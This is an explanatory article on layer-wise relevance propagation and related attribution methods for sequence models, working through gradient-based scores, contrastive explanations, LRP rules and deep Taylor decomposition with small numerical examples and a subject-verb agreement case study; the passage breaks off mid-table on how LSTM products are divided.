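# Layer-wise relevance propagation and other local attribution methods for sequence models, and what they show about how a model works

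## What an attribution score is and what it could tell us

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It works backwards from the output value, dividing it layer by layer until every input and internal unit has a share, called its relevance. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 for image classifiers, and others have since adapted it to networks that process text. LRP belongs to a family of attribution methods, which all give each part of an input a score but calculate it differently. Most people see these scores in an attribution map, a passage of text in which the colour behind each word shows its score.

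A language model that continues the sentence "The keys to the cabinet" has to choose between "is" and "are". The verb should agree with "keys", but the closer noun, "cabinet", is singular. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) used about 1.35 million sentence beginnings from Wikipedia, training a small network on some of them to predict whether the next verb was singular or plural and testing it on the rest. The network erred in 0.83% of all test cases, but in roughly 6% of those where the last noun before the verb was an "agreement attractor", a noun like "cabinet" whose number is opposite to the subject's. People make the same mistake, as *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) recounts. General-purpose language models, even small ones, now mostly choose the correct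 verb. The six tested in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) did so in 92% to 97% of sentences that all contained an attractor. When a model picks "are", we can ask which words it used to make that choice.

### From tokens to logits

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) learned in training, often with a thousand or more entries. From then on, the model computes only with vectors. An intermediate vector at a given position in the text is called a hidden state. At the end, the model takes the dot product of its last hidden state with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each result is a logit, the raw score for that token coming next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating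 them and dividing each exponential by their sum.

A recurrent network takes the tokens in order and updates a running hidden state at each one. To arrive at "are" it has to register that "keys" is plural, store that fact while "to the cabinet" goes by, and match the right noun to the verb, as *Under the Hood* (2018) breaks the task down. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), the type that Linzen and colleagues used, does its storing in a cell $c_t$ with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every token:

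$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state carries over, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $g_t$ enters, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state $h_t$. A plural marker written to the cell at "keys" lasts as long as the forget gate stays near 1.

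A transformer has no running state. It keeps one vector for every position, and information moves between positions by attention. Each attention head computes three vectors from each position's hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ sets the attention weight $a_{ij}$, and the head then adds up the values in proportion to their weights. In the arrangement that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use for models that generate text from left to right,

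$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors and $W_O$ is a learned matrix. Queries and keys decide where information comes from; values decide what arrives.

After attention, each position passes through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The entries after the nonlinear function are the model's neurons. A normalisation layer rescales the vector to a standard size before attention and again before the MLP. Attention and the MLP each add their result to the hidden state, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The last hidden state is therefore the original embedding plus everything that any head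 or MLP has added at that position. Ferrando and colleagues show that the logit is a sum of direct contributions from components if we ignore the final normalisation. Components also contribute indirectly by changing the input of later layers, but these indirect contributions are not separate terms in the sum.

### Three simple scores

Local attribution takes one model, one input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and one output number $f(x)$, and gives each $x_i$ a score for its part in that number. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define it as splitting a single prediction into contributions from each feature. "Local" means that the scores apply only to this prediction, though *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reserves the term for the effect of infinitesimally small changes. The $x_i$ need not be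 tokens. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers score neurons and attention heads with much the same techniques, so the formulas below also apply to a model's internal components.

The gradient measures sensitivity. It is the rate at which the output changes when one nudges the input. Since a token enters the model as a whole vector, its gradient is a vector too, and a common way to reduce it to one score is to take the length:

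$$S_i^{\text{grad}} = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert$$

A length has no sign, so this score leaves open whether the token pushed the output up or down. Gradient×input keeps the sign. It multiplies the gradient with the embedding, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

$$S_i^{\text{g×i}} = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

This is the share that token $i$ would have if the model were a linear function with the slopes it has at this point. Leave-one-out does without slopes. One removes the token, runs the model again and takes the difference:

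$$S_i^{\text{loo}} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

The three do not always agree. Each function below takes two numbers as inputs, and "removing" an input means setting it to zero. Each cell gives the score of $x_1$, then the score of $x_2$.

| Function | Inputs | Output | Gradient | Gradient×input | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3x_1 + x_2$ | 1, 2 | 5 | 3, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$ | 1, 0.5 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
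| $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$ | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 2, 3 | 6 | 3, 2 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |

For the linear function, gradient×input and leave-one-out give the same scores, which add up to the output. The function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ levels off once the sum passes 1. When both inputs equal 1, the slopes are zero and removing either input leaves the output unchanged. The gradient, gradient×input and leave-one-out scores are therefore all zero, even though the two inputs together produce the whole output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) uses a small network of this kind to argue that gradients and single removals both miss saturated inputs. The same could happen in a sentence with two plural cues. For the product, gradient×input and leave-one-out instead credit each input with the full 6, so the scores add up to twice the output.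 Such products are common in sequence models, where a gate multiplies a cell and an attention weight multiplies a value.

Leave-one-out is also difficult to apply to text because a token cannot simply be absent. Deleting "keys" leaves "The to the cabinet", which is hardly English. Replacing it with a vector of zeros or a special marker for unknown words gives the model an input of a kind it has had little or no training on. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) found that replacement by zeros gave high scores to punctuation and to the word "to" in classifiers that judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. Replacing "keys" with "key" yields a natural sentence, but the score then measures the effect of the plural rather than the effect of the word. Sarpong and Commey make the more general point that every attribution method makes assumptions, explicitly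 or by default, about what it means for an input to be absent and what the real input should be compared with.

The main reason to use gradients despite their flaws is that they take little computation. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every token at once, while leave-one-out needs an extra run for each token. Scoring neurons this way also takes one extra run each, or a hundred thousand runs for a model with that many neurons. LRP also needs just one pass each way, but it explains a different quantity. According to Arras and colleagues, gradients explain the derivatives of the logit, whereas LRP and its relatives divide up the logit itself, which requires treating parts of the model as if they were linear. Other alternatives are integrated gradients, which average over many inputs, and scores taken from attention weights.

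### Explaining a choice between two words

All of these scores depend on which output number we choose to explain. A map for the logit of "are", the obvious choice, mixes together several causes of a high logit: the sentence needs a verb at this point, the present tense is likely, "are" is a common word, and the subject is plural.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, proposed to explain a difference instead: why the model favours a target token over a chosen alternative, the foil. The number to explain becomes

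$$f(x) = \text{logit}_{\text{are}}(x) - \text{logit}_{\text{is}}(x)$$

and the formulas stay as they were. Evidence that raises both logits equally cancels out. In their example the language model GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient×input on the single logit usually gives the top score to the token just before the prediction, here "from", which accounts for the "-ing" and little else. When the foil is "crying", the contrastive map favours "dog". When the foil is "walking", it favours "stop". So one prediction has several correct maps, one for each foil, and a map without a stated foil is hard to interpret.

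There is also a mathematical reason to prefer the difference. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute scale. The difference does have a meaning, because the softmax denominator cancels and

$$\text{logit}_{\text{are}} - \text{logit}_{\text{is}} = \log \frac{p(\text{are})}{p(\text{is})}$$

If the logit for "are" is 3 higher than the logit for "is", then "are" is about twenty times as probable as "is", whatever the other logits are. For that reason, studies of agreement nearly always explain this difference. This deliberately limits the result to the number of the verb, so it doesn't explain why the model expected a verb.

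### Inputs, components, computation

Suppose the contrastive map for "The keys to the cabinet" shows "keys" in deep red and everything else pale. The map is direct evidence about inputs, such as whether "keys" mattered to the choice of "are". It contains no information about components, such as which neurons and heads carried the effect from "keys" to the verb, though LRP and the gradient methods can also score internal units. No set of scores, however good, implies that the model found the subject of the sentence and made the verb agree with it. That is a claim about computation, though many readers will infer it from the map.

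An attribution map can show which word a model relied on without showing what rule it followed. Two sentence openings from Linzen and colleagues illustrate this. The coming verb agrees with "toys" in "The toys of the boy", but with "boy" in "The toys that the boy". A model that always agreed with the first noun would choose the correct verb in the "of" sentence, and a faithful map would show "toys" in red, just as it would for a model that had learned the grammar. Only the "that" sentence would distinguish the two models. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that language models do worse on some kinds of attractor sentence than on others, and suggests that they may rely on specific patterns or surface cues instead of a general rule of agreement.

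Supporting all three claims for one behaviour takes a lot of work. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, did so for the choice between a singular and a plural verb after "The key(s) to the cabinet". They studied pythia-1b, an open model with a billion parameters and checkpoints saved throughout training. They ranked neurons with relevance patching (RelP), a score that uses LRP's coefficients in place of ordinary gradients, and treated the ranking as a "hypothesis generator". After adding a few neurons by hand and pruning the redundant ones, they had a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. To test it, they ran the model on one sentence of a pair while giving the circuit its activations from the other, so that the input was singular and the circuit's activations plural, or the reverse. The average log ratio between the two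 verbs went from +3.48 to −2.29. Swapping the noun would have taken it to −3.48, so intervening on the circuit produced 83% of the full change.

That result supports a claim about which components matter. To learn what they compute, Yao and colleagues had to look at what they respond to. Ten of the neurons act at the subject's position. They activate strongly on plural nouns, and about as weakly on singular nouns as on words that are not nouns. The head carries the subject's number to the verb's position along a single direction in its output. Eight more neurons affect the choice of verb, some in favour of the correct form and some against it. The circuit also worked on relative clauses and on natural sentences from Wikipedia, but it failed on templates with an added adverb. Yao and colleagues do not regard it as the complete mechanism, since a second head and some neurons at the preposition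 carry part of the signal. The final selection of components also involved judgement calls. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had earlier needed about a hundred neurons to control agreement on a standard benchmark.

After 2,000 training steps, about 1.4% of the total, pythia-1b already chose the right verb in 99% of the test pairs. At that stage, two heads in layer 15 carried the subject's grammatical number. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end of training, though the model's behaviour hardly changed. An attribution map with "keys" in red could be correct for both the early and late models without showing that the mechanism inside the model had changed.

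### Faithfulness and plausibility

English speakers who see "keys" in red will probably find the map convincing because it matches the rule they know. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, if a model wrongly continues with "is" because of "cabinet", a map that attributes the choice to "keys" is plausible but not faithful.

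The worst case Jacovi and Goldberg describe is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They also imagine a system whose heatmaps mark random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to distrust predictions whose maps mark punctuation, and would make better decisions, even though the maps don't reflect how the model works. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful, and neither is a person's approval of the map. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people could judge by eye whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

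By their standard, even a test that treats the grammatical subject as the right answer is suspect, because it depends on a view of what the model *ought* to rely on. That standard seems too strict for agreement, at least where a model chooses correctly despite several attractors and has few other cues available. Still, the test assumes that the model relies on the subject, and such assumptions get weaker as the task becomes less clear-cut.

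Heatmaps rely on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently. This assumption fails for the product $x_1 x_2$ and for much of what happens inside a gate or an attention head. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore expect that no method will be faithful on every input, and they propose judging how faithful a method is for particular models and kinds of input. Research on circuits measures faithfulness by how well the model's behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, usually by replacing those activations with averages. A circuit can score well on this measure without it being clear what its parts compute.

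## How relevance is passed back through one layer

LRP starts from the demand that the scores add up to the output, which gradient×input does not always meet. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to divide an image classifier's output among the pixels, so that a person could check which parts of a picture had counted for "cat" and which against. They required the total to stay the same in every layer on the way back:

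$$f(x) = \sum_{j} R_j^{(L)} = \dots = \sum_{i} R_i^{(1)}$$

This requirement is called conservation. Positive relevance is evidence for the class and negative relevance is evidence against it. In one test, Bach and colleagues gave a network trained on handwritten digits an image of a 2 and explained the network's output for the class "6". The lower part of the digit had positive relevance. The upper arc, which a 6 lacks, had negative relevance that outweighed the rest, in line with the negative score for "6".

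Conservation alone does not make a relevance map informative. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that giving every pixel an equal share of the relevance, or giving all of it to the first pixel, would satisfy conservation. Neither map would depend on how the network uses the pixels. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm, so many different rules qualify.

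### The basic rule

Take a layer in which unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a weight $w_{ij}$ connects it to unit $j$ above. In the forward pass, unit $j$ adds up what it receives and applies a nonlinear function $g$:

$$z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j, \qquad a_j = g(z_j)$$

Leave the bias $b_j$ aside for now. On the way back we already know $R_j$, the relevance of unit $j$. The basic rule, also known as LRP-0, divides it in proportion to what each lower unit contributed to the sum:

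$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

The fraction is unit $i$'s share of the input to unit $j$. For each $j$ the shares add up to 1, which guarantees conservation. The outer sum adds up the relevance that unit $i$ gets from the units it feeds. Relevance passes through the function $g$ unchanged, so $g$ does not appear in the formula. But $g$ helps determine $a_j$, and so how much relevance unit $j$ gets from the layer above.

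A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work out by hand. Its hidden units use ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = 2h_1 - h_2$$

For the inputs (2, 1) we get $h_1 = 3$, $h_2 = 1$ and $y = 5$. The output starts with relevance 5. Of this sum $h_1$ contributed 6 and $h_2$ contributed −1, so these are their relevances. One layer further down, the inputs contributed 2 and 1 to $h_1$, and 2 and −1 to $h_2$:

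| Input | Relevance from $h_1$ | Relevance from $h_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $\tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 6 = 4$ | $\tfrac{2}{1} \cdot (-1) = -2$ | 2 |
| $x_2$ | $\tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 6 = 2$ | $\tfrac{-1}{1} \cdot (-1) = 1$ | 3 |

The total relevance is 5 in every layer. The input $x_2$ gets positive relevance through $h_2$ because it lowers $h_2$, and $h_2$ lowers the output.

### Where biases come in

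A bias is a constant that contributes to $z_j$ without coming from any input. The usual treatment, which Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, trace back to Bach and colleagues, is to count it as one more unit, with activation 1 and weight $b_j$. It then belongs in the denominator and takes a share like any other unit. Nothing lies below it, so its relevance stays there, and the real inputs of unit $j$ receive

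$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right)$$

A bias can absorb relevance or add to it. If $h_1$ had a bias of 1, its sum would be 4 and the inputs would receive three quarters of its relevance. With a bias of −1, the sum would be 2 and the inputs would receive one and a half times its relevance.

In extreme cases, LRP assigns all relevance to a bias and none to the inputs. For example, the function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ can be written as a small ReLU network, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. When both inputs equal 1, the hidden unit outputs zero, so the whole output comes from the final bias. Gradient×input also assigns zero to both inputs here.

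*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) notes that leaving the bias out of the denominator restores exact conservation. Bach and colleagues mention spreading the bias's share over the inputs afterwards. Both approaches credit the inputs with the bias's contribution, which would be there without them. For language models, Arras and colleagues keep the bias in the denominator and suggest testing the code by setting every bias to zero and checking that the token relevances add up to the logit.

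### Why the basic rule equals gradient×input

In the small network, the slope of $y$ is $2 - 1 = 1$ with respect to $x_1$ and $2 + 1 = 3$ with respect to $x_2$. Multiplying each slope by its input gives (2, 3), the same result as the basic rule. The two methods agree for every ReLU network without biases, which can be proved layer by layer.

Suppose that the relevance of each unit in some layer is its activation times the slope of the output with respect to it, $R_j = a_j \, \partial y / \partial a_j$. This is true at the top, where $R_y = y \cdot 1$. If unit $j$ is active, ReLU leaves its input unchanged, so $a_j = z_j = \sum_k a_k w_{kj}$. The denominator of the basic rule cancels against $a_j$:

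$$R_i = \sum_{j} \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} = a_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij} \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} = a_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}$$

An inactive unit has zero activation, so it has zero relevance, and no gradient passes through it. The same relation therefore holds one layer down, and so on down to the inputs.

The argument also explains why these scores conserve the output. Without biases, doubling all the inputs of a ReLU network doubles the output, and for any such function gradient×input adds up to the function's value. Doubling both inputs of the product $x_1 x_2$ quadruples it, which is why its scores added up to twice its value. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that relevance scores still equal gradient×input in a network with biases, provided the biases stay in the denominator, though the inputs' scores then no longer add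 up to the output. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reached the same conclusion by comparing how each method divides up the joint effects of several inputs.

With other activation functions, LRP and gradient×input give different scores. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* shows that LRP amounts to gradient×input with the slope $g'(z)$ of each activation function replaced by the ratio $g(z)/z$. For tanh, which levels off at 1, the slope at $z = 2$ is about 0.07 but the ratio is 0.48, so LRP still passes a good deal of relevance through a unit whose gradient is close to zero. If $g(0)$ is not zero, the ratio becomes very large near $z = 0$. A sigmoid has the value 0.5 at $z = 0$, so its ratio is about 50 at $z = 0.01$. The scores then concentrate on a few inputs, and *Hidden Conflicts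 in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) calls LRP's behaviour in such cases erratic. The gates of an LSTM are sigmoids, and LRP for recurrent networks has separate rules for the products in which they occur.

### Noisy gradients

For a deep ReLU network, the equality with gradient×input is a weakness. Such a network is piecewise linear, with one piece for each pattern of active and inactive units. The gradient is constant within a piece and jumps at its border. With more layers, the pieces become smaller and more numerous, so two almost identical inputs can have very different gradients even when their outputs are nearly the same. Researchers call this the shattered gradients problem.

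The small network has such a border where $x_1 = x_2$. At (1.01, 1) the output is 4.01 and the basic rule gives (1.01, 3.00). At (0.99, 1) the output is 3.98 and the rule gives (1.98, 2.00). Changing one input by 0.02 moves about one unit of relevance between the inputs. The cause is $h_2$, whose activation is only 0.01 at the first point because its two inputs nearly cancel. Their shares are therefore 101 and −100, and multiplying even a tiny relevance by these shares gives much larger amounts of opposite sign. One border does little harm, but a deep network has thousands of units whose activations may be close to zero.

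### The ε-rule and the γ-rule

Two modifications of the basic rule address this. Bach and colleagues add a small number $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The shares can no longer grow without limit, but they now add up to less than 1, so some relevance is lost. The loss is greatest for units whose inputs nearly cancel. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $h_1$ in the example at (2, 1) passes on three quarters of its relevance and $h_2$ only half. The inputs receive 1.67 each, so a third of the output is lost. In practice, an $\varepsilon$ chosen for numerical safety is much smaller. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues used 0.001 for an LSTM that reads questions about images.

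The γ-rule comes from Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It strengthens positive weights before computing the shares. Writing $w^+$ for the positive part of a weight (the weight itself if positive, otherwise zero), the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k a_k (w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+)}\, R_j$$

Biases aside, the rule conserves total relevance. Negative contributions count for less as $\gamma$ grows, and in the limit the rule divides relevance among positive contributions only.

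With $\gamma = 1$ every positive weight in the small network doubles. The contributions to $y$ become 12 and −1, with a sum of 11, so $h_1$ gets $\tfrac{12}{11} \cdot 5 \approx 5.45$ and $h_2$ gets about −0.45. The shares in $h_1$ remain two thirds and one third. The contributions to $h_2$ become 4 and −1, with a sum of 3, which makes the shares $\tfrac{4}{3}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{3}$. Then

$$R_{x_1} \approx 3.64 - 0.61 = 3.03, \qquad R_{x_2} \approx 1.82 + 0.15 = 1.97$$

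Near the border where the basic rule jumped, both modifications give steadier scores:

| Inputs | Output | Basic rule | ε-rule, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | γ-rule, $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01, 1 | 4.01 | 1.01, 3.00 | 1.79, 1.95 | 2.01, 2.00 |
| 0.99, 1 | 3.98 | 1.98, 2.00 | 1.84, 1.86 | 1.98, 2.00 |

All three rules take the same amount of computation. *Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016) implements each one in four steps per layer: compute the denominators with the modified weights, divide each $R_j$ by its denominator, pass the results back through the same weights, and multiply by the activations $a_i$.

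### Three answers for one network

At (2, 1), the basic rule ranks $x_2$ first and the γ-rule ranks $x_1$ first. Leave-one-out ranks them equally, because setting either input to zero lowers the output from 5 to 2.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule, gradient×input | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| γ-rule, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 2.29 | 2.71 | 5 |
| γ-rule, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 2.56 | 2.44 | 5 |
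| γ-rule, $\gamma = 1$ | 3.03 | 1.97 | 5 |
| Positive contributions only | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The basic rule and leave-one-out disagree about $x_1$ because the slope changes between the actual input and zero. The basic rule uses the slope at the actual input, where each unit of $x_1$ adds 1 to the output, so it gives a total effect of 2. Leave-one-out takes $x_1$ all the way down to zero. Halfway there, at $x_1 = 1$, the hidden unit $h_2$ switches off and no longer reduces the output, so the slope rises to 2 and the total effect is 3. The two methods agree about $x_2$ because no unit switches as $x_2$ falls to zero.

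The γ-rule differs instead because it gives less weight to the negative contribution of $h_2$, and $x_1$ is the input that raises $h_2$. The negative relevance $x_1$ receives through $h_2$ shrinks from −2 to −0.61, and the positive relevance $x_2$ receives for lowering $h_2$ shrinks from 1 to 0.15. The ranking of the two inputs reverses at $\gamma \approx 0.21$. Montavon's tutorial uses 0.1 for a digit classifier and 0.25 for a larger image network, so these two ordinary settings would rank the inputs differently.

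Even though we know every weight of this network, whether $x_1$ or $x_2$ is "more important" depends on how we define importance. Conservation doesn't determine which input is more important, because every LRP row adds up to 5, apart from rounding. With a real model, when one word appears in darker red than another, the difference depends on both the model and the rule. In this example, the rules agree that $h_1$ supports the output and $h_2$ opposes it by much less, but they could disagree about hidden units in another network.

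A positive $\gamma$ would be preferable if it brought the scores closer to an independent standard. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* reports that larger values of $\gamma$, especially in lower layers, give more robust scores that are empirically closer to Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, over all orders in which the inputs could be added. In the small network, both Shapley values are 2.5. With $\gamma = 0.25$ the γ-rule almost matches them, but with $\gamma = 1$ it is slightly further off than the basic rule, so a larger $\gamma$ does not always bring the scores closer to Shapley values.

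### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues chose their formulas because they were sensible and conserved relevance. Montavon and colleagues looked for a derivation, and started from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point $\tilde{x}$ by its slopes there:

$$f(x) = f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x}) \cdot (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) + \text{higher-order terms}$$

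If the reference point is a root, meaning that $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, and the higher-order terms are small, the terms of the sum divide the output among the inputs. For an image classifier, a good root would be the same picture without the object. Finding one for a whole deep network is hard. The search takes many steps, and Bach and colleagues warn that the nearest root may look the same to a person as the original image, so the difference between them would be uninformative. The slopes can also change erratically with small changes in the input, a problem called gradient shattering.

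Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one unit at a time. It assumes that the relevance of unit $j$ is its activation times a factor $c_j$ that stays constant nearby, $R_j = a_j c_j$. For an active ReLU unit, expanding around a reference point $\tilde{a}$ on the same linear piece gives

$$R_j = \tilde{a}_j c_j + \sum_i (a_i - \tilde{a}_i)\, w_{ij}\, c_j$$

where $\tilde{a}_j$ is the unit's value at the reference point. There are no higher-order terms because the unit is linear where it is active. Each term of the sum is the relevance that unit $i$ receives from unit $j$.

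The choice of reference point determines the rule. If we take the origin and there is no bias, the term is $a_i w_{ij} c_j$, which is the basic rule. For the γ-rule, we start from the actual activations and reduce them all in proportion to their size, but $1 + \gamma$ times as fast where the weight is positive, until the unit reaches zero. At that point the reduction in $a_i$ is $t\, a_i (1 + \gamma)$ for a positive weight and $t\, a_i$ for a negative one. Multiplying by $w_{ij}$ gives $t\, a_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)$, the numerator of the γ-rule. The hidden unit $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, which equals 1 at the inputs (2, 1), shows what the choice does:

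| Reference point | $h_2$ there | Resulting rule | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | basic rule | 2 | −1 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | ε-rule, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 1 | −0.5 |
| (0.67, 0.67) | 0 | γ-rule, $\gamma = 1$ | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | positive contributions only | 1 | 0 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0 | squared weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row uses the nearest root, (1.5, 1.5), which makes the shares proportional to the squared weights. It also reverses the sign of $x_2$'s share, because $x_2$ lowers $h_2$ relative to the origin, where $x_2$ is zero, but raises it relative to (1.5, 1.5), where $x_2$ is larger. At the ε-rule's reference point, which is not a root, $h_2$ still has half its value, and that half is exactly the relevance the rule loses.

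Samek and colleagues use this picture to explain why the basic rule is noisy in deep networks. Its reference point, the origin, is far from the actual activations, so the comparison brings in factors unrelated to the case at hand. The ε- and γ-rules use closer reference points. Samek and colleagues also conclude that the rules no longer look like heuristics, but this seems only half right, because the derivation replaces the choice of a formula with the choice of a reference point, and the mathematics doesn't determine which reference point is right.

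Montavon and colleagues tested their deep Taylor decomposition rules on a network with one hidden layer that had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9. The rules lost no relevance and assigned no negative relevance, while a single Taylor expansion of the whole network at a nearby root lost a large part of the relevance. The theory guarantees both results for the rules in this kind of network if no bias is positive, so the results confirm the derivation but don't show that the heatmaps are faithful. Most of the relevance in the heatmaps fell on the digit to be detected, which is better evidence of faithfulness, but this was also true of the single expansion.

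For deeper networks the derivation is approximate, because $c_j$ depends on everything above unit $j$, which in turn depends on the activations below. Samek and colleagues argue that two nested sums dilute this dependence enough to treat $c_j$ as constant. Later critics have attacked this assumption. Large image networks also have positive biases, which Montavon and colleagues treated as extra units.

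### What the designer still has to choose

Applying LRP requires choosing a rule for each layer. For image networks, Samek and colleagues recommend the basic rule at the very top, the ε-rule below it, and in the lower layers either the γ-rule or a related rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately. The input pixels need a different rule because their values can be negative and have known limits. Montavon's tutorial follows this scheme for VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights.

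The scheme does not automatically carry over to other networks. Samek and colleagues report that the ε-rule worked well on a text classifier built on word embeddings. A rule that counts only positive contributions gave maps that were too unselective for ordinary image classification, but it did best in a model that answers questions about images. Arras and colleagues use the ε-rule for the linear layers of language models.

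Negative activations, which are common in language models, cause another problem for the γ-rule. A positive weight on a negative activation makes a negative contribution, which the rule would strengthen. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) describes a generalised version that strengthens contributions with the same sign as the unit's total. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) instead splits the model into a pair of networks with only non-negative weights, so that LRP does not need $\gamma$ and yields two relevance maps per layer.

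*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) calls on researchers to justify the rule they choose for each layer. If a task has an objective measure of quality, Samek and colleagues suggest trying several combinations of rules and keeping the one that scores best, though the result is only as good as the measure. Tuning $\gamma$ until the heatmap looks right selects for plausibility. In the small network, this could have made either input look more relevant.

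## Recurrent networks and state-space models

The LRP rules described so far divide sums, in which each input contributes a definite part of the total. An LSTM also contains products. When an input gate of 0.5 multiplies a candidate value of 0.8, the result is 0.4, and there is no comparable way to say how much of it came from the gate. Gradient×input assigns 0.4 to each factor, so the attributions add up to twice the result, as they did for $x_1 x_2$. LRP needs a separate rule for products, and the choice of rule can determine which inputs appear in the map at all.

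Written out in full, the candidate and the input gate of an LSTM are

$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g), \qquad i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$

where $x_t$ is the embedding of the current token, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ have the same form as $i_t$, with their own weights. Each gate multiplies another value, the signal: $f_t$ multiplies the old cell state $c_{t-1}$, $i_t$ multiplies $g_t$, and $o_t$ multiplies $\tanh(c_t)$. Every time step therefore has three products.

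### Dividing a product

Researchers have tried four ways of dividing the relevance $R_p$ of a product between its two factors, a gate $z_g$ and a signal $z_s$. The last column gives the shares for $z_g = 0.9$, $z_s = -0.5$ and $R_p = 1$.

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Example (gate, signal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | $0$ | $R_p$ | 0, 1 |
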